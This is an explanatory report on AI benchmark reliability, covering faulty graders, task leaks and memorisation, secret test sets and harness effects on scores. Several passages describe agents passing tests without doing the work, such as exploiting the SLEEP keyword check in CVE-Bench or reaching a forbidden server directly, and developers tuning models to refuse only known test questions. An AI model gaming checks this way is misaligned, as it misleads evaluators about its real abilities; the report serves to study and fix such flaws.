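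A frozen task set is better for comparing models as long as they still fail a fair share of the tasks. A saturated set is nearly worthless for measuring the most a model can do, so the tester has to add harder tasks, even if the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Safeguard tests also need regular updates, because a developer can train its model to resist the attacks in last year's set while attackers keep inventing new ones.

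A tester can keep results partly comparable between versions of a task set by leaving some tasks unchanged. METR kept 102 of its original 170 tasks unchanged in version 1.1, enough to compare older models across the two versions. These tasks are less useful for comparing the newest models, which already solve most of the older tasks.

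## Checking tasks and graders for errors

Freezing a task set preserves its mistakes. A faulty grader can fail correct work or pass bad work, and these errors affect every later model tested. Some of them cancel out in the average, so a believable score is not evidence that the grader works.

### Five kinds of fault

Some tests require details that the task never states. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had reported that part of the program ignored type hints, notes that state what kind of data a variable holds. The project's own fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test script imports by name. The task description doesn't include that name, so a model that fixes the fault without using it fails before any check runs.

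Other tests check for fixes that the task description doesn't request. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the description reports only that a root-finding function misses the root zero. The project's repair also fixed two other faults, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

Tests can also let incomplete work pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined KernelBench, in which models write small programs for graphics chips. The grader feeds each program random numbers and compares its output with a correct program's, but never varies the data's shape or memory layout. A program that works for only one shape therefore passes, which inflated the share of programs graded correct by about 31 percentage points. In 38% of the airline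 tasks in another benchmark, τ-bench, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

If the reference answer is wrong, the grader fails correct answers. The finance newsletter theagenticanalyst checked the answer keys of a 220-question benchmark and judged 163 faulty, for errors such as wrong figures and wrong periods. In 75 cases, a correct answer would fail. These are one analyst's judgements, made with some help from language models.

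Finally, the environment a task runs in can break. OSWorld tests how well agents use a computer, partly through tasks on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because the sites had changed. They estimated that this understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points, the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause. Problems can also come from the tester's own systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. Some, for instance, have tests that need a network connection. At least one run elsewhere had solved 11 of the 16.

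*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a rule that reviewers can use to tell a faulty task from a weak model. If an agent runs out of time because it chose a slow method, the agent has failed. If most developers working from the same description would write something that the tests reject, the task is at fault.

### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified contains the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept in 2024 after expert engineers reviewed 1,699, with three engineers checking each task. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by faulty tasks. It still found so many faults that it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes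 its later audit of SWE-bench Pro.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (the public part) |
| How OpenAI chose tasks to review | Its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | An automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, and a further team to check each reported fault | AI agents and a researcher; in parallel, five engineers per task |
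| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 by the agents and researcher; 249 by the engineers |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

Of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 49 had tests that required unstated details, as in the pylint case, and 26 had tests for unrequested features. The other seven had various problems.

The second audit, of SWE-bench Pro, had a better design. The first covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy. The second used a filter that checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for unearned passes as well as unfair failures. The agents could run the tests and explore the code, which helped them tell a real gap in the instructions from one that a programmer could fill by reading nearby files. The engineers assessed each task themselves before seeing the automated analysis.

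The engineers and the agents disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI estimated in the end that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit doesn't show how many faults the filter missed.

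### A score above the ceiling

If a model could not solve any of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its score could not exceed

$$\frac{500-82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

In April 2026, however, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the system card, this was an average of five trials on all 500 tasks, which is 469.5 tasks solved per trial. The model must therefore have solved on average at least 51 or 52 of the 82 faulty tasks per trial, or about 63%, even if it solved all 418 others every time.

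The figures for SWE-bench Pro conflict in the same way. The engineers judged 34.1% of its tasks broken, including 9.4% whose tests were too lenient. Lenient tests don't stop a model from passing, so only the other 24.7% should lower the maximum score, which would be about 75%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%.

Lucky guesses can't account for the gap. If a model had a 10% chance of guessing the missing detail in each of the 82 tasks, it would gain about eight tasks per trial, which would raise the ceiling only to 85%. Guessing also can't explain how a model gets the detail right 63% of the time, averaged over five trials.

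Memory explains some of the passes on faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly request. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Anthropic checked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare every repair with the project's own. When Anthropic removed the suspicious tasks at its usual threshold, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, and Anthropic concluded that memory did not explain the improvement. That conclusion is reasonable for the lead, but it doesn't show how the model passed the faulty tasks. The check looks mainly for copied code and comments, so it has very little to detect when a model remembers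 only the name of a function. Anthropic says its results are consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks.

The other likely explanation is that many of the tasks were hard but possible. OpenAI described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and its selection rule allowed tasks that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs. OpenAI also accepts that some models might think of creating `get_annotation` unprompted. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an earlier review for Epoch AI, counted a task as faulty because the description mentioned a problem with negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, though a careful programmer might well fix both.

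Memory and skill probably both contributed to the total score. Separating their effects would require the results for each of the 82 tasks and a comparison with similar tasks from code the model had never seen.

### Why the rate among failures is too high for the whole set

OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks it reviewed. Applied to all 500, it would mean 297 faulty tasks and a ceiling of about 41%, half of what models were already scoring. The rate is so high because faults cause failures, so anyone who collects failed tasks collects a disproportionate number of faulty ones. If $f$ is the share of all tasks that are faulty, $b$ is the chance that the model fails a faulty task and $a$ is the chance that it fails a sound one, then

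$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{fb}{fb + (1-f)a}$$

Suppose 90 of the 500 tasks are faulty, and the model fails 82 of those and 56 of the 410 sound ones. Faulty tasks then make up 59.4% of the 138 tasks it fails, but only 18% of the whole set.

Brand and Denain extrapolated more cautiously. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, inspected 40 and judged 14 invalid, or 35%. Applying that rate only to the 85 unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole set. Including tasks that one or two of the systems had solved raised it to 10%. Both estimates are well below the 16.4% that OpenAI later counted, although Brand and Denain say they judged the tasks very strictly. OpenAI's larger panels may explain part of the difference, since a report from a single engineer was enough to trigger a second check. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but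 still cites its estimate of 5–10%.

Reviewing failures also misses tasks that models pass without solving them correctly. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, about 26, with incorrect repairs. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review repairs that the automated grader had passed, and found that the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a working repair for reasons such as untidy code, so these rejections are not a direct count of the grader's errors.

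OpenAI had a stake in its audits of both coding benchmarks, because they rank its models against those of its competitors. Anthropic's system card reported SWE-bench Pro scores of 77.8% for Mythos Preview and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and a company that is behind benefits if people stop trusting the ranking. But OpenAI's examples are easy to check. Anyone can open the pylint test and see that it imports a function the description never mentions, and OpenAI published evidence that its own model had memorised answers. Its interests are more likely to have affected which benchmarks it audited, when it audited them and which tasks it classed as broken rather than difficult. An outside team could test the last of these by reviewing the flagged tasks mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which were which.

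### The FrontierMath corrections

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. When the benchmark was new, expert mathematicians reviewed each problem. Epoch AI then arranged a second review of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and, to be cautious, assumed that 10% had errors.

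Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, Epoch released a second version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
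| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 135 | 12 | 338 |

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose while the order of the models stayed broadly the same. That makes sense if a wrong answer key costs every strong model the same point. Comparisons between models can survive many faults of this kind, but a claim about the most a model can do cannot.

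Epoch's early estimate came from a random sample, so it avoided the bias of looking only at failures. It was still too low, because reviewers can count only the errors they notice. If they catch one error in eight, a set with errors in 42% of its problems will appear to have errors in about 5%. The two reviews may not have counted exactly the same kinds of error, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

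### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults like these and their own experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The first part, task validity, requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The τ-bench tasks that the do-nothing agent passed violate this rule, since passing them required no knowledge of airline tickets. The second part, outcome validity, requires that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. Under the third part, reporting, designers should publish the faults they could not remove and estimate how much those faults affect the scores.

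Many of the items are practical, such as clearing away everything left over from the previous task, keeping the reference answers where the agent cannot reach them and stating exact tool versions. A grader that searches for a correct phrase should not accept the same phrase after "not", or a reply that lists every possible answer. When Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting.

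They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the length of the delay. The grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, even if the database never paused. This flaw inflated results by 32.5 points. The team found a second flaw because agents passed another type of attack suspiciously often in trial runs. The attack was supposed to make the application contact a forbidden server, but the agents could reach that server directly. Blocking direct access lowered their success rate by 10 points.

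Some designers now assess their own work against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a benchmark for scientific research, briefly covers all three parts and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. Such self-assessments give readers something specific to check, but they are not independent.

### Checking a task set in practice

A tester can find many of these faults before any model takes the test. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that the description, the tests and the environment can each look reasonable alone but not fit together, so the tester has to run them together. For the calendar task, the tester applies the project's own repair and runs the fourteen checks, all of which should pass. The tester repeats this several times on the machines that will run the trials, because some tests pass or fail at random. Next,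 the tester submits no repair, and the task should fail. If doing nothing is the right response, as with the non-refundable ticket, the grader should also require the agent to explain why.

Neither check would have caught the pylint or SymPy faults, because each project's own repair passes its own tests. To find tests that are too strict, the tester needs independent experts to solve a sample of the tasks using only what the model will see. If an expert's repair works but fails the tests, the tests are wrong. The experts can also write deliberately incomplete repairs, such as one that corrects the meeting times when the clocks go forward in spring but not when they go back in autumn. If an incomplete repair passes, the tests are too lenient.

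Tasks that worked when they were written can stop working later. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven of the failures it recorded, or 4.7%, to broken tasks, including some that relied on search engines that had shut down. It recommends re-running a sample from each category of task just before release.

After models have taken the test, reviewers should examine random samples of both failures and successes. Suppose a model fails 150 of 500 tasks, and reviewers examine 50 failures and 50 successes. They find 20 faulty tasks among the failures and three among the successes. They would then estimate that 40% of the 150 failed tasks and 6% of the 350 passed tasks are faulty, which is 81 tasks, or about 16% of the set. If they had examined only the failures and applied that rate to all 500 tasks, they would have estimated 40%.

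A language model used as a grader needs a test of its own. WebArena, another benchmark that Zhu and colleagues examined, used one that accepted an empty reply as correct on some tasks. When the tester compares its marks with those of human experts, as the AI Security Institute does, it helps to count its two kinds of error separately. If the grader wrongly passes a share $\alpha$ of bad answers and wrongly fails a share $\beta$ of good ones, a model with a true score of $S$ will appear to score

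$$S_{\text{reported}} = S(1-\beta) + (1-S)\alpha$$

Suppose a grader passes 10% of bad answers and fails 5% of good ones. A model with a true score of 64% gets 64.4%, so nobody notices the grader's errors. A model with a true score of 10% gets 18.5%. A grader that seems accurate on capable models can therefore be badly wrong about weak ones, so it needs checking on answers from both.

When a low score benefits developers, as on a test of how much a model helps with biological weapons, they have little reason to check whether the grader is too strict. Outside reviewers of such a test should therefore start with the answers that the grader failed.

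## Keeping tasks secret and detecting leaks

A well-designed task loses much of its value once a model has seen the answer. Testers use "contamination" to mean a model's exposure to test tasks or answers, either in training or during the test. Contamination usually raises scores, because the model can recall answers it was supposed to work out. It could also lower scores on a test of dangerous knowledge, because a developer that has the questions could train its model to refuse those and little else.

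### How tasks leak

Tasks leak most simply when someone posts them online, where developers collect text to train their models. But SWE-bench Verified also leaked through the open-source projects that supplied its tasks. The repairs that solve those tasks appear in the projects' code and release notes, and in copies across GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A developer could therefore remove every copy of the benchmark from its training data and still train on the answers.

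Tasks can also leak during testing. An outsider who tests a commercial model normally sends each task to the developer's servers through an interface called an API, so the developer could store both the task and the model's answer. If the model can search the web, it may find the answer there, and its search terms may reveal a secret task to the search company.

Many people also handle the tasks. OpenAI hired almost a hundred software engineers to review tasks for SWE-bench Verified, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with two of the company's researchers. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, and a sponsor may see the tasks it funds, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Any of these people could keep a copy of a task or paste it into a chatbot to check an answer.

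Scores alone reveal some information about a secret task set. A developer that tests fifty checkpoints on the set and releases the one with the highest score has fitted its model slightly to that set, without reading any of the tasks.

### What each defence misses

A canary string is a long random string that the designer puts in every task file, so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. This works only if developers filter their data and people who copy the tasks also copy the string. A canary string could not protect SWE-bench Verified. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told Latent Space that code taken from GitHub doesn't contain one.

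Designers can also encrypt the task files or protect them with a password, as OpenAI recommends. This stops web scrapers from collecting the tasks, even if the designer prints the password beside the download link. The protection fails as soon as one user uploads the unpacked tasks somewhere else.

A model can't have been trained on tasks written after its training ended. Some testers write new tasks themselves, and others collect dated material, such as questions that people posted online after a certain month. This protection lasts only until developers train the next models, and a new question may still repeat an old one from the training data.

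Hiding a benchmark's name helps less than keeping its tasks secret. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on public puzzle games without telling them the name of the benchmark or the game, but warns that a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

Blocking internet access stops a model from looking up answers during the test, but it can't remove anything the model learned in training. A commercial model may also use tools on the developer's servers that the tester can't see or control.

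A held-out set, which the tester withholds from developers and the public, protects against most of these routes, but it is hard to use without revealing the tasks.

### ARC Prize's three sets

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests abstract reasoning, has a detailed public policy on keeping its tasks secret. In its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions. Each version has public tasks, which anyone may use, and two secret sets. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about an ARC-solving program, gives the set sizes for the first two versions, and ARC Prize's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives them for the third.

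| Version | Public test tasks | Semi-private tasks | Private tasks | Largest accepted gap between public and semi-private scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | 55 | 55 | 15 points |

ARC Prize uses the private set for a competition. Entrants submit their whole program, and the organisers run it on computers with no internet connection. The tasks never leave those computers, and only a few trusted parties have access to them. For ARC-AGI-2, a program can run for at most 12 hours on four graphics cards.

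Leading AI companies don't hand over their models' weights, so ARC Prize has to send them the tasks. It uses the semi-private set for this and requires a zero data retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to store the tasks or the model's answers. ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It can't search a company's servers to confirm that the tasks are gone, and its procedure doesn't include secure hardware that might make such a search unnecessary.

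It also keeps web search off, because a search could put semi-private tasks on the web. When it verifies an outsider's program, it first reads the code to check that the program doesn't record the tasks or contact an unknown service. It tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, which limits how much they can learn from repeated scores.

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, though Anthropic said it would not train new Claude models on the data. ARC Prize declined to run its secret tasks on the model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company keeps the data because some misuse shows up only across many requests.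 Anthropic now offers some customers zero retention for a limited time. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but does not explain how the two sides resolved the problem.

ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. Public tasks are more exposed, so if the gap between the scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when models approach 100% on both sets, as they now have on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison depends on knowing which set is harder. For ARC-AGI-3, the April 2026 paper describes the secret games as significantly harder than the public ones, while the testing policy as of November describes the public games as harder.

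### Training on similar tasks

A developer can prepare a model for a secret test set without access to any of its tasks. It can have a model invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that models have "overfit" the first two ARC benchmarks in a related way, because the public and secret tasks were too similar. They can't tell whether developers intended this, or how much it raised the scores.

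Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3. ARC Prize sends a model each grid as rows of numbers and mentions neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini 3 called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses to display those numbers. By far the most likely source of this colour code is ARC material in its training data. But anyone may train on ARC's public tasks, so this is not evidence that the secret ones leaked.

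For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore designed secret games that differ from the public ones. Training on similar games may still help. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, beating the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this was consistent with training on that type of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Kamradt is right that a single game is not enough to settle the question. The smaller gain across all of Witness is better evidence, but two benchmarks can differ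 in many ways besides how closely a developer has prepared for them.

### OpenAI's memory test

Developers can search their own training data for benchmark text, for instance by looking for any run of 13 words that appears in both. Outsiders have to question the model instead. In February 2026, OpenAI published a large test of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, covering its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

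For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, its description, the project's own fix and the grader's tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get each of the three models to reproduce memorised details of the task. It adapted its approach between turns and could change its questions, the background instructions and the opening words of the model's reply. With 500 tasks and three models, this allowed up to 22,500 turns.

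After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new detail about the task had appeared and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had access to the answers, and its questions could have revealed them, so a second judge checked every strong case for this. People then reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI chose to publish.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced a change to the pattern that Django uses to check usernames. GPT-5.2, given part of a description about missing usernames, produced the exact condition from the fix, which also covered missing passwords. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the astronomy program Astropy word for word.

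The Claude example is weaker evidence than it seems. The repair deleted that comment, so Claude could have learned it from an older copy of Astropy, which the model is given during the test anyway. The Gemini example is much stronger because the model recalled the new pattern as well as the old one. OpenAI published examples but didn't count the contaminated tasks for each model, so the test shows that leaks happened but not how much they raised any model's score.

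OpenAI also ran the test on SWE-bench Pro, which served as a rough control. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. If GPT-5 had been giving the models the answers, the test would probably have produced many strong cases there too.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts did the questioning. They started with a task's ID and a few general facts, then revealed more one step at a time, checking each reply for details they had not yet given. This makes it easier to see where a detail came from, but it takes far more human labour.

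A model that doesn't recite a task may still have seen it, and may need a better prompt to recall it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method works consistently across types of leak, levels of access and stages of training.

### Comparing old tasks with fresh ones

To estimate how much a leak raised a score, a tester can give the model both the old public tasks and fresh tasks that test the same ability. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the fresh ones. But it will also do worse if they happen to be harder, so the tester needs a second model that has not seen the public tasks. If $P$ is a model's score on the public tasks and $F$ its score on the fresh ones, the part that memory explains is roughly

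$$M = (P_{\text{suspect}} - F_{\text{suspect}}) - (P_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{clean}})$$

*CoEval* (2026) tried this with a leak the researchers created themselves. They trained a small open model to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 fresh ones.

| | Public questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 points |
| Model that memorised the public questions | 100% | 74% | 26 points |

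Even the clean model lost 9.5 points, presumably because the fresh questions were harder, which leaves about 16 of the 26 points in the second row for memory. A tester who looked only at that row would blame memory for all 26. The extra training also seems to have taught the other model some science, since it beat the clean model by 21 points on questions neither had seen.

The subtraction assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. Results on ARC-AGI-1 show how wrong this can be. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. It searches through combinations of hand-written operations and never learned from web text, so leaked training data can't explain the drop. Its author may have chosen operations that suited the public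 tasks, and ARC Prize also considers the semi-private ones harder. Yet a solver by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. Difficulty alone might explain why OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9% to 5% on the same two sets.

It is also hard to find a commercial model that has certainly not been trained on the tasks, so testers often compare scores on older and newer tasks instead. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) has 1,000 data science tasks based on questions from the site Stack Overflow, 904 from before June 2024 and 96 from later. The average score was 3.5% lower on the later tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, a difference of only about seven of the 96 later tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. Recent models may also have been trained on the later questions, so the researchers were right to treat the comparison as a sensitivity check and not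 as proof that memorization played no part.

Rewriting each old question keeps the difficulty closer to the original. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the scores of 47 released models on original and rewritten questions. The researchers first contaminated some models by known amounts to find the smallest leak their method could detect. They concluded that contamination raised scores across models but rarely changed their order. If that holds more widely, a leaked benchmark may still rank models usefully even when its scores are too inflated to rely on.

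*CleanScore* (2026) tested the rewriting method on deliberately contaminated models and found that it missed part of the leak's effect. For example, the researchers reworded multiple-choice questions but left the options unchanged, so a model that had memorised the correct option could still pick it. The gap between scores on the original and rewritten questions is therefore better read as a minimum estimate of the leak's effect.

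Some benchmarks pass these checks. *GIM* (2026) compared ability estimates from public and private tasks for 47 model configurations and found them almost the same. The correlation was about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public tasks. The benchmark was new, so its public tasks had had little time to leak.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't inspect a secret task for faults, as they can with the pylint test, so they have to trust the people who wrote it. They also can't re-run the evaluation to check the score. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 76.1% on the public set and an official 72.9% on the semi-private one. A reader with access to the same system could repeat the public test, but only ARC Prize can repeat the semi-private one.

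Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the questions or answers private to reduce contamination, but it also recommends that testers read the questions before they choose a benchmark. Publishing the questions without the answers partly resolves this conflict. Readers can then spot an unclear question, though not a wrong answer key, and a developer can still have a strong model work out the answers and train on those.

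Testers often release a sample of tasks. ARC Prize takes its official ARC-AGI-3 scores from the semi-private games but publishes recordings of models playing the public ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of these recordings. The recordings show readers how a model goes wrong, but only in games that don't count towards the score. A sample that closely resembles the secret tasks is a better guide to their quality, but also better training material for developers. ARC Prize deliberately made its public games different from the secret ones, so they give outsiders little help in finding faults in the secret games.

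Trusted reviewers can read the secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement. This is the only remedy that can find faults before the score appears, but every reviewer could leak the tasks, and the public has to trust the reviewers as well as the tester. The value of a review also depends on what it covers. ARC Prize's panel of three academics oversees its methods, security and publication rules but does not check every result.

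With delayed publication, the tester keeps the tasks secret until the models have taken the test and then releases everything. Outsiders can then check every task and repeat the test on the same models, and a hash published beforehand can prove that the tester didn't change the files. But once released, the tasks are of little use for testing later models, and readers may learn of a fault months after a company has relied on the score.

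Retiring tasks regularly spreads out that burden. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year so that its main results come from less exposed tasks. Evaluators can publish the old tasks once nobody depends on them, although scores on the new version aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Even a year between versions may be too long. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%, but by November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

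For a test that measures models over several years, publishing and replacing some of the tasks each year seems the best compromise. Suppose a tester has 400 secret tasks and publishes a hash of each one. Every year, the tester picks 100 at random, publishes them with their graders and the models' transcripts, and writes 100 replacements. If outsiders find that 12 of the 100 published tasks are faulty, they can estimate that about 12% of the whole set was faulty, including the 300 tasks they haven't seen.

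## Choosing the harness, tools and budget

A tester with sound, secret tasks still has to choose the harness, which is the software around the model, and decide how much the model may spend. On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the secret ARC-AGI-3 games, each from a different harness.

### What a harness does during a long task

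A language model has no memory between replies, so each time the harness calls the model, it resends the instructions, the earlier commands and their output. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each command with its output takes up 2,000, the calendar repair fills it after 100 steps.

The harness then has to drop something. The simplest method, rolling truncation, deletes the oldest messages. If the model found at step 12 that the fault was in the time-zone file, it loses this finding soon after step 111 and may have to search for the fault again. Compaction replaces the earlier messages with a summary. A 5,000-token summary would leave room for about 97 more steps, but the model loses anything the summary leaves out.

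Harnesses also differ in which tools they offer, whether they retry failed commands and whether they return the model's reasoning to it at the next step. OpenAI points out that a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failures, but never finish it in a simpler one. The score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%.

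### Astra's two scores

The dispute over ARC Prize's harness began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

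OpenAI ran this test itself and wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepted much of the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports an experiment with Duke University that illustrates the danger of harnesses built for a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, in a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

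ARC Prize tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra meant keeping its hidden reasoning between requests and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons:

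| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

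The two headline scores come from different rows because Astra did best at max effort in one harness and at high effort in the other. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. That fits OpenAI's explanation for Sol, because a model that loses its reasoning after each move depends more on how well it can reconstruct the game. The explanation doesn't cover why low effort did worse than none. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may have contributed.

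The 62.7% score can be used to compare models. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test it only at high effort. Astra's 54.8% at high effort is therefore the closer match, although the two companies' "high" settings may not involve the same amount of reasoning. The comparison may be uneven even with a shared harness. The Decoder suggested that ARC Prize may have connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

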